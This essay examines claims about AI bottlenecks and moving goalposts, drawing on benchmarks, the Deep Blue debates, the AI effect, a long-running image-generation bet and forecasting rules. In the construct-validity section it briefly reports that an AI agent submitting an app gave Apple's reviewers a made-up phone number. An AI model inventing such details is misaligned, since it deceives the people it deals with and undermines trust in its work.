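# Shifting bottlenecks and moving goalposts in judging AI progress

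## What counts as a bottleneck and what counts as moving the goalposts

People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) often name a single obstacle that they think is holding it back, such as too little training data, too few chips, clumsy robot hands or slow responses. When that obstacle eases, somebody names another. Observers call this pattern shifting bottlenecks. Similarly, soon after a machine passes a test that looked decisive, a harder one tends to replace it, which observers call moving the goalposts. People often use both phrases as accusations, and both need a definition before anyone can check them against the record.

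In programming, for example, the technology blogger Anand lists four complaints about AI in the order they arose. The first was that models could not write useful code. The second was that they could write it, but without information about the project it had to fit into. In February 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came out with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, enough for roughly 30,000 lines of code, and the code editor Cursor began to index whole projects. The third complaint was that a model could read the project but still not fix a reported fault on its own. In March 2024 a coding agent named Devin solved 14% of SWE-bench, a collection of real fault reports from open-source software, where the previous best was 2%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset, have since passed 70%. The fourth and latest complaint is that the system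 ships fixes faster than programmers can review them or make sure the code is stable.

This is one practitioner's account. The 14% and the 70% come from different sets of problems, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of improvement. The order of the complaints does not depend on either number.

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The second complaint also depends on the difference between training, which sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and inference, which is running the finished model. A long context window is used during inference. The programmer provides the project and the model reads it afresh each time, so nobody has to train a model on that company's code. This eased what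 looked like a gap in the model's knowledge without adding any knowledge to its parameters.

### What a bottleneck claim commits its maker to

A bottleneck claim is a claim that one named constraint is now the binding constraint on what AI systems can do or how widely people use them. If the claim is true, easing that constraint would increase capability or use at once, while easing the others would not.

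Suppose a model writes 20 sound fixes a day and the programmers can review 8, so the project accepts 8. Doubling the model's speed would leave that figure at 8, while doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to 16, so review is the bottleneck. With three times as many reviewers, the programmers could check 24 fixes a day. The project would then accept all 20, and the model would be the bottleneck. Someone who called review the bottleneck before the hiring was right, even though the claim stopped being true afterward.

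The claim that X limits progress now is often confused with two stronger claims. One is that X is necessary, meaning that the result can't be reached without it. A single system that gets there without X refutes this. The other is that X is sufficient, meaning that the result follows once X is in place. Anyone who believed in early 2024 that coding models lacked only a view of the whole codebase was making this second claim, and it did badly. The million-token context window came in February, but in March a score of 14% on SWE-bench still counted as a leap. The claim that X limits progress now applies only to a particular time. It can be true even if engineers later find a way around X, or if easing X brings only a small gain before another constraint limits progress.

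In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought this would require general intelligence, and that a program with it might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a chess computer without general intelligence, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games.

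To claim that a task requires some ability is also to make the task a test for that ability. For example, if general intelligence is necessary for unbeatable chess, then unbeatable chess is sufficient proof of general intelligence. A machine that plays unbeatable chess without general intelligence shows that the claim is false and the test is invalid. This is why disputes about bottlenecks and goalposts are so often the same dispute.

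### Four outcomes

A bottleneck claim can end in one of four ways. The examples are Anand's; sorting them under the four words involves some interpretation.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Developers overcame the obstacle. | Models read only text; since GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of September 2023, they have also read scans and charts. |
| Bypassed | Progress took a route that did not need the obstacle overcome. | Document software needed thousands of labelled samples for each new type of form; general models pick up a new type without them. |
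| Displaced | The obstacle eased and another constraint took its place. | Models came to see the whole codebase, and then could not fix a fault alone. |
| Standing | The obstacle still limits. | Firms lack a dependable way to tell when a model that answers from their own documents is silently wrong. |

Whether an obstacle counts as removed or displaced depends on the result the claim was about. GPT-4V removed the obstacle for someone who wanted a machine to read a scanned page. For someone who wanted to trust a machine with long files full of charts and tables, the obstacle was displaced, because GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored under about 50 on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of such files. Newer models have better vision, but Anand notes that they still need testing on this work. Many public bottleneck claims can't be scored because they don't name a result.

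### How a standard changes

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success when a system has met the old one or is about to. The change may be fair or unfair, depending on what kind of change it is and the reason for it.

The mildest kind of change is a harder test of the same ability, such as a file of fifty scanned pages instead of one. Switching to a different ability is a bigger change, as when critics answered Deep Blue's chess victory by pointing out that it could not hold a conversation.

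A stricter reliability requirement keeps the task the same but raises the share of attempts that must succeed. Anand's list includes an example about AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions. Once agents could chain steps together, users objected that errors compound and that nobody could trust a run of 20 steps. Arithmetic supports this objection. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes 20 in a row about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and it needs roughly 99.5% per step to finish nine runs in ten. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their own errors, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it explains why a system can look nearly finished in a demonstration and still be far from reliable.

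The last kind of change is a switch from what a system can do to whether people use it. The fourth coding complaint, that a human must still read the fix even when the model can write it, is an example. The need for human review still limits use after the model's ability has improved.

Standards also move down, which draws less comment. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, that no computer would beat Levy within ten years, and none did. *John McCarthy*, Meyer's 2011 obituary, lists the bet among the field's over-promises but adds that Deep Blue eventually proved McCarthy right. That verdict turns a lost bet into a win by dropping the deadline and replacing Levy with Kasparov.

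The meaning of "reliable" can shift in the same way. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reports a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a given success rate. Anand credits Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, with about 16 hours of "reliable execution". That figure is the model's horizon at a 50% success rate, so it fails half of tasks that long, and few employers would call that reliable.

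Vague terms make it easy to lower a standard. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) roughly means a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability, but no single definition is generally accepted. *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, quotes an essay in which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes that today's best systems have met some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Anyone who wants to claim or deny that AGI has been achieved can therefore choose a definition that supports their position.

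### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting an achievement as intelligence, or as AI, once a machine has managed it. The mathematician Claude Shannon anticipated it before any computer could play decent chess. One reason he gave for building a chess machine, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), was that success would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

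The best-known saying about the effect, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, is usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter credited him with that wording in 1979, but Tesler writes in *CV* that what he said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was criticizing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another name for anything a machine or an animal turns out to be capable of. The popular version loses his point about human vanity and concerns only the boundaries of a research field.

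The saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" is usually attributed to McCarthy. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found no printed instance earlier than Meyer's obituary of McCarthy, published in October 2011, days after McCarthy's death. Meyer had taken McCarthy's Lisp course at Stanford and wrote that he heard the remark from McCarthy himself. He is the only direct witness, and no document from McCarthy's lifetime supports the attribution. Three widely read books, by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, repeat it based on a 2012 article.

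The idea is much older than that sentence. O'Toole's earliest example is from 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that a chorus of critics met each success, in checkers or in simple informal problems, by saying "that's not thinking". By 1984 people were repeating "If it works, it isn't AI" without attributing it to anyone.

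Raphael and McCarthy were talking about the label "AI", whereas Tesler and McCorduck were talking about people who narrow the concept of thought to exclude machines. A technique can lose the label without anyone denying anything about minds. Meyer recalls, for example, that automatic garbage collection, by which a program reclaims memory it no longer needs, once counted as advanced AI. It is now an ordinary algorithm in every smartphone.

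Judging AI only by the work that still carries the name leaves out successes that have lost the label. IBM's website for the Kasparov matches said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, the computer scientist Richard Korf (1997) replied that the machine's core method came out of the earliest AI research. That method searches through moves and counter-moves, scores the positions reached and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Korf saw IBM's answer as part of a wider pattern. Expert systems, computer vision and speech understanding had each succeeded and acquired their own conferences, and their researchers had stopped calling the work AI, which left the parent field with its failures and untried ideas.

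Chess is another example of the shrinking concept. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game of an earlier match, which Kasparov went on to win 4–2. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He stopped treating chess as a test of thought after Kasparov lost a single game, more than a year before Kasparov lost a match. He also said openly that he had changed his mind, and the evidence did count against the belief he gave up.

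Many commentators held that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched millions of moves "blindly". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) replied that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from parts that are not themselves intelligent, as neurons are not, so this objection would rule out every possible machine and arguably the brain. He still agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, or at most a little intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. A future machine could overcome this second objection.

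McCarthy, who supposedly made the complaint about moving labels, discounted Deep Blue's victory. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) noted that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. Early chess programs had picked out promising moves and ignored the rest, as people do. Around 1969 programmers abandoned this approach because it sometimes discarded good moves, and relied instead on faster machines to examine every move. In the terms of the table, they bypassed the problem of selective judgement. McCarthy thought this had set the science back a good deal, and he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine. He also held that brute search would fail at Go, which offers up to 361 moves in a position against about 40 in chess, and that a Go program would have to split the board into regions and analyse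 them separately.

*Summits and Goalposts* offers a general rule for such cases, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A revised standard is legitimate if the critic explains what ability is missing and builds a test that a machine might pass, as the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have done in successive versions. It is goalpost moving if the revision only protects the conclusion that machines cannot think. A legitimate revision resembles what Newtonian astronomers did when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and an observer found Neptune there. Goalpost moving resembles the work of Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and added epicycles that accounted for each anomaly afterwards but predicted nothing new.

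McCarthy satisfies this rule because he said in advance what would impress him, while the "blind search" critics fail it. But the rule judges only how critics behave, not whether they are right. A critic could follow it by proposing a new, well-designed test every year, yet never concede that passing any of them meant much. A stronger rule would require critics to say beforehand what passing a test would show.

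### Three readings

There are three competing explanations for why new bottlenecks and new tests keep appearing. The first is that AI keeps overcoming obstacles, so the latest claim that "AI cannot do this" deserves little more trust than earlier ones. The second is that machines passed the old tests without having the ability those tests were meant to measure, so the harder tests correct a mistake. The third is that the scarcest part always limits progress, just as a lagging component, which the historian Thomas Hughes called a "reverse salient", holds back any large technical system. Each improvement then exposes the next constraint.

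## The case that obstacles keep falling

People who think obstacles will keep falling point to a long list of things that AI supposedly could not do, until someone found a more general method or more computing power. They conclude that the next claim that AI cannot do something deserves more skepticism.

The best-known historical argument comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that can use ever more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge, and it gives four cases. In chess, deep search beat programs that encoded expert understanding, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built around words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, building in human knowledge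 helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Sutton thinks this happens because researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, when falling costs multiply it within a few years.

McCarthy was largely right that search alone would not be enough at Go. A winning program also had to learn to judge positions, which it did by playing against itself. It did not need to split the board into regions, which McCarthy had thought necessary.

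Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the same argument to language models. He says that in 2017 he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computing, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and a couple of numerical methods that keep training stable. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why anyone should expect the present list of gaps to be the last. Amodei replied that barriers have a history of "dissolving within the big blob of compute". Critics said that models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they could not reason, but the models then turned out to be good at code and mathematics.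 He granted that the need for data is a real barrier and that continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model has been put to use, may be another. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, but with that concession his claim is moderate.

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that every time people have said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI has later done it with better pattern-matching.

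### How a named gap gets closed

People who expect obstacles to keep falling also offer a reason to think the pattern is more than luck and could continue. Once critics name a gap and somebody builds a test for it, developers have a target and can direct money, data and researchers at it.

The use of ordinary software is a recent example. Amodei told Patel that models' clumsy computer use was one of the things holding back deployment, but he also recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. Companies are working on the problem partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. They now build practice environments where models learn to operate particular programs such as Slack.

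Patel objected to this, paraphrasing an argument he associates with Sutton, who is sceptical of language models. The argument is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom environments to learn Excel. On that view, the practice environments look like the hand-built knowledge that *The Bitter Lesson* warned against. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a wide range of web text and began to generalise, and he expects the same from a wide enough range of practice tasks.

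Researchers who think the whole approach is wrong are also getting money. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes some who are pursuing alternatives such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves. Alexander builds on this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, arguing that the leading companies have little reason to take a risk on anything else as long as more computing keeps improving language models. If the returns stop, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out ideas they already have, after which progress resumes where it left off.

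*Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* argues that around the end of 2024, one way of turning computing into results may have been stalling just as another took over. The journalist who wrote it had predicted that June that the next generation of language models would disappoint. He withdrew the forecast after the arrival of "reasoning" models, which spend extra computing at inference to work through a hard problem.

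One handover between technologies doesn't guarantee another, and Alexander himself gives an example where they stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, as better engines replaced those that had reached their limits. The record has since stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody was willing to pay for the next generation.

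### The recent scores

Benchmarks provide the most exact evidence because they have dates and scoring rules. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of math problems in a collection maintained by the research group Epoch AI, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. Correcting errors in the answer key can raise scores without any gain in ability, but this would explain the whole rise only if nearly every original problem had been faulty.

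In programming, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year, according to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*. Both scores come from the same set of problems, unlike the pair in Anand's account. OpenAI later found that leading models had seen some of those problems in training, so part of the gain may come from memorization. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, have also risen, but the exam is not saturated.

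Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of that report, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.)

METR's time horizons measure something closer to work. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes, roughly sixty times as long. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which barely changes the trend. The larger problem is that the best models have reached 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. The series can therefore no longer show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

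METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because models fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose it is a quarter as long. If both double every four months, which is close to recent estimates, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% figure after two doublings, in eight months. On these assumptions, unreliability looks like a short delay. But a firm that needs 99% success learns little from either horizon, and the lag might be far longer at that level.

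Forecasts that the curve was about to flatten have done badly so far. Alexander recounts that in early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and projected a slowdown, but the next model released was far from their projection. He groups this with United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would level off and forecasts that solar power's growth would slow, both of which proved wrong year after year. These cases show that a trend can continue long after experts expect it to slow, but not how often this happens, because Alexander was collecting premature predictions of a slowdown and left out the correct ones.

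### A bet on five pictures

The bet between Alexander and a reader called Vitor avoids this difficulty because they fixed its terms before anyone knew the result. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the stated relations.

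Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these failures, and that they would go away with a few months of research. Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them looked "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, done as stained glass, with a key-carrying raven perched on her shoulder
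- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best image model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes. The prompts could show robots instead of humans, because some models refused to draw people.

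Three months later Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, announced that Google's Imagen had already satisfied three prompts. Many readers disagreed, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked ten of its raters to judge each image. The cat was the only image they clearly accepted. They split evenly on the llama, whose bell looked like a globe attached to its rear, and none of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. Surge AI's Edwin Chen graded newer models in January 2024, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test about a year later.

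| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts met |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| Around December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong post | 4 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

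In September 2022, two judges' counts of the prompts Imagen got right differed by two, which is more than the increase in Surge AI's own count over the next sixteen months. A judge with a stake in the result can therefore create the appearance of considerable progress, even under rules that both sides accepted.

The rules were also lenient, because only one of ten images had to match each prompt. If a model draws a prompt correctly one time in ten, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of getting at least one of ten images right. A model with that one-in-ten success rate on every prompt would meet at least three of the five about 77% of the time. GPT-4o didn't need this leniency to win, since it got all five right on the first try. A model that was right only half the time would do that once in 32 attempts.

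Vitor clearly lost on the five prompts. Alexander was also wrong to expect a win within a few months, since the accepted win took three years. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus also expected a win too soon. On the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance at 90%, and the answer was no.

The day after Alexander declared victory, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but denied that the win showed mastery of compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data, and that developers can always produce extra examples to patch a known failure. Developers close other named gaps in the same way, and Marcus's point is that they may close only the part that somebody named. He asked GPT-4o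 four times for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed each time.

But memorisation can't be the full explanation. Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and that it did much better than DALL-E 2 in his informal tests. Alexander found that GPT-4o got a longer prompt wrong, one involving a fox, a newspaper headline and a raven. He compares the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects better planning to fix it, though he admits he can't prove this. The evidence fits a skill that has improved but still fails as the number of unusual relations increases.

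### Marcus's wall

Marcus had set out his wider position in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay in *Nautilus* magazine in March 2022. He argued that neural networks work well when a rough answer is good enough but are untrustworthy when mistakes have serious consequences. He thought that more data and computing power would not fix this by themselves, and that the field should combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables.

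The title was wrong if read as a forecast that progress was about to stop. The scores above came afterwards, and some of the failures Marcus cited as evidence no longer occur. Alexander recalls that in 2020, after GPT-2 failed to add 2 and 1, Marcus suggested investing in different approaches.

Marcus has since described his main claim of 2022 more narrowly. He says it was that scaling up the training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and he thinks this still seems true. The narrower claim is harder to dismiss, because models became much better at reasoning after developers added reinforcement learning and more computing at inference. A defender of Marcus can therefore say that the old method did need something new. Amodei can reply, as he did to Patel, that results from reinforcement learning improve with more training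 in the same way, so it is another use for the blob of compute. Both descriptions fit the facts. But Marcus's claim was about only one method, and developers got past the obstacle with another, so his essay was a poor guide for forecasting what AI would be able to do.

Marcus now predicts that clear failures in image composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. He offered Alexander another bet, but he didn't specify how long a search could take and still count as "easy".

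### From past obstacles to the next one

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives one way to set the size of the discount. If *s* out of *n* past obstacles fell, and nothing else is known about how often obstacles fall, the chance that the next one falls is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For an invented record in which 8 of 10 fell, the rule gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. The added 1 and 2 prevent a short record from producing certainty, so even ten out of ten gives only 92%.

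The answer depends a lot on who wrote the list, because people retell stories about obstacles that fell and forget the ones that remain. Amodei's examples had all fallen because he chose them to illustrate barriers that dissolve. If a search turned up five forgotten obstacles that still stand, the record would be 8 fallen out of 15, and the estimate would drop to 53%. Some of the fallen obstacles may also be the same obstacle under different names. If three of the eight, say grammar, meaning and whole paragraphs, fell to a single advance and should count once, the record would then be 6 of 13 and the estimate 47%.

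Vague claims distort the record in a different way. People can't agree on when a claim like "AI lacks real understanding" has failed, so such claims are either left off the list or scored to suit whoever compiles it. The remaining claims have clear tests, and claims with clear tests attract money and data. A 75% failure rate among them is much weaker evidence about an obstacle that nobody knows how to measure.

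Counting recent claims as survivors is an error in the other direction, because developers have hardly had time to work on them. Counting how many obstacles fell within, say, three years of being named would correct for that and give forecasters a date. If only 4 of the original 10 fell that quickly, the estimated chance that a current obstacle falls in the next three years is 42%, even though the chance that it eventually falls is still 75%. A fair count would need claims written down before the outcome was known, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

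Alexander reasons from elapsed time rather than from lists of obstacles. For a trend that nobody understands, he defaults to Lindy's law, under which the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has run for *s* years has a chance of *s*/(*s* + *t*) of running at least *t* more. If the present era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he uses the same formula to estimate a 25% chance that an advance as large as the one that produced language models nine years ago will come within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the broader approach that language models belong to, he estimates a 25% chance within about five years.

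Alexander concludes that the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level. That is reasonable up to a point, but his rule is meant for cases of complete ignorance. A forecaster who knows how much electricity, data or money the trend consumes can make a better prediction than one based only on how long the trend has lasted.

Patel's question to Amodei raises another complication: a goal such as replacing a whole job may require several obstacles to fall. If five remain, Laplace's rule, applied to the invented record of 8 out of 10, gives a 75% chance that any one of them falls but only a 29% chance that all five do. If a single advance would remove all five, the chance stays close to 75%. Amodei expects the remaining gaps to close together as training broadens, while Patel suspects that closing each gap will reveal another of a different kind.

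## The case that the old tests measured too little

When a system passes a test and little else changes, the test may have been a poor one. On this view, people who replace it are learning from the result. They chose the old test as a stand-in for a broader ability, and the system passed it without showing that ability.

Patel suspects that each closed gap will reveal another because he thinks the old tests measured too little. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he grants that sceptics often deserve criticism for moving the goalposts, but he thinks some of the shifting "is justified". If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have felt certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models have acquired the abilities he once thought would be enough: general understanding, few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) and reasoning. Yet they can't fully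 automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is roughly how he defines AGI. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

Patel had expected that a model with those skills would be able to do office jobs, and that firms would give it the jobs once it could. Since firms haven't done so, at least one expectation was wrong, but he can't tell which from that alone.

The answer depends on how quickly the consequences should have appeared. Suppose a forecaster thinks a test is equally likely to be good or bad. She gives an 80% chance that a pass will change office work within three years if the test is good, and a 10% chance if it is bad. After three years without change, the probability that the test was good falls from 50% to 18% by Bayes' rule. If she lowers the 80% to 30% because she thinks firms adopt even capable software slowly, it falls only to 44%. Patel dismisses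 slow adoption as an excuse, which puts him near the first case.

### Problems that reveal themselves gradually

Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts from about 2023, that early tests tend to fall short because people can't see the full extent of some problems until they have solved part of them. In his example, a self-driving car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn about windblown trash, and it has to cope with trash before it can drive enough miles to encounter fire crews. Nobody he knew of had foreseen that people would put traffic cones on the cars' hoods to confuse them. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.

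Newman thinks the same happened with exams. He writes that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said it took substantial reasoning to get a top score in Advanced Placement biology, a college-level exam for American high-school students. GPT-4 did very well on it, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He used it for the belief that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to full intelligence. Climbing a hill takes someone higher, but that is no reason to think more climbing will get him to the sky. Dreyfus's point is only about what an early success proves, so it leaves open whether another route exists or whether this one goes further than he expected.

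In his own essay, Newman observed that the tasks AI was then mastering needed no background knowledge of a workplace and no long process of revision, and he warned against assuming that large, open-ended work would soon follow. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including Newman, 2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic's Claude had since written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and that it could compile the Linux kernel. The job took weeks of agent time and cost about $20,000. Newman had found a real gap between the tests and the larger goal, but on software projects much of it closed within about three years.

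### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test with low construct validity can give a score that is too high or too low.

Kapoor and colleagues explain how tests can both overstate and understate what AI can do. If a task is specified precisely enough to grade automatically, developers can also train a model on very similar tasks. Always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor would be worse off relying on a model that does this. On the other hand, an agent may fail a task it could have done because it ran into a CAPTCHA or a website's usage limit.

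They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, a job with fewer of these artificial limits. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. A benchmark that graded only the code would have missed both problems. Development cost $25 in model use, while almost all of the $1,000 total went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. This was a single run, so it can't show how often an agent would succeed.

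*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a stricter check for designers to make before they build a test. They should spell out what the ability requires, then ask whether a system without that ability could still pass. If it could, the test fails the check. Deep Blue showed that chess fails it as a test of general intelligence.

A well-conceived test can also have faulty questions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark. It chose problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had test cases that reject correct solutions. A programmer who wrote a correct fix every time could therefore lose up to 16 points out of 100. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

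Other audits check whether a project's maintainers would accept fixes that pass the tests. Kapoor and colleagues think such checks help with validity but can't show the most an agent could achieve with a large budget. A wrong answer key is reason enough to replace a test, with or without a theory about missing abilities. Wrong answer keys also mean that some of the failures sceptics and enthusiasts argue over may have nothing to do with the models.

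### Revenue as a measure of ability

Patel cites AI companies' revenue as evidence that models still lack important abilities. He says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that firms would spend trillions on models that could replace them. He writes that the AI companies' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning 10,000 times too small.

His estimate of a gap of four orders of magnitude was wrong when he wrote it. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year, near the bottom of his range, a gap that large implies revenue of $2 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the company's annualised revenue, its current sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that revenue, the same gap would require knowledge workers to earn $200 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces in a year.

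The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| Revenue counted | Annual rate | $20 trillion divided by revenue | Orders of magnitude |
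|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Patel's claim, December 2025 | $2 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| OpenAI alone, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 1,000 | 3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | 185 | 2.3 |

Adding Anthropic to the 2025 row would at most halve the ratio, because its revenue in the following quarter was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year. The sum for 2026 is rough because the two companies count revenue differently. The wage total is Patel's round figure, and raising it to $50 trillion would add 0.4 to every entry in the last column.

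A factor of 185 is still large, but it doesn't measure missing ability, because revenue depends on price as well as on the amount of work done. If models did all the world's knowledge work for 1% of what people now earn for it, AI companies would take in $200 billion a year, still 100 times less than those wages. Patel himself expects fierce competition between AI companies to continue, which would push prices down, and The Straits Times lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recent recovery.

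Revenue can also change much faster or more slowly than ability. Anthropic's revenue over twelve months rose about thirteenfold between September 2025 and September 2026, but that does not mean its models became thirteen times as capable. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, but this is not evidence that its models stopped improving. Revenue, which Patel's argument uses as a stand-in for ability, therefore has poor construct validity itself.

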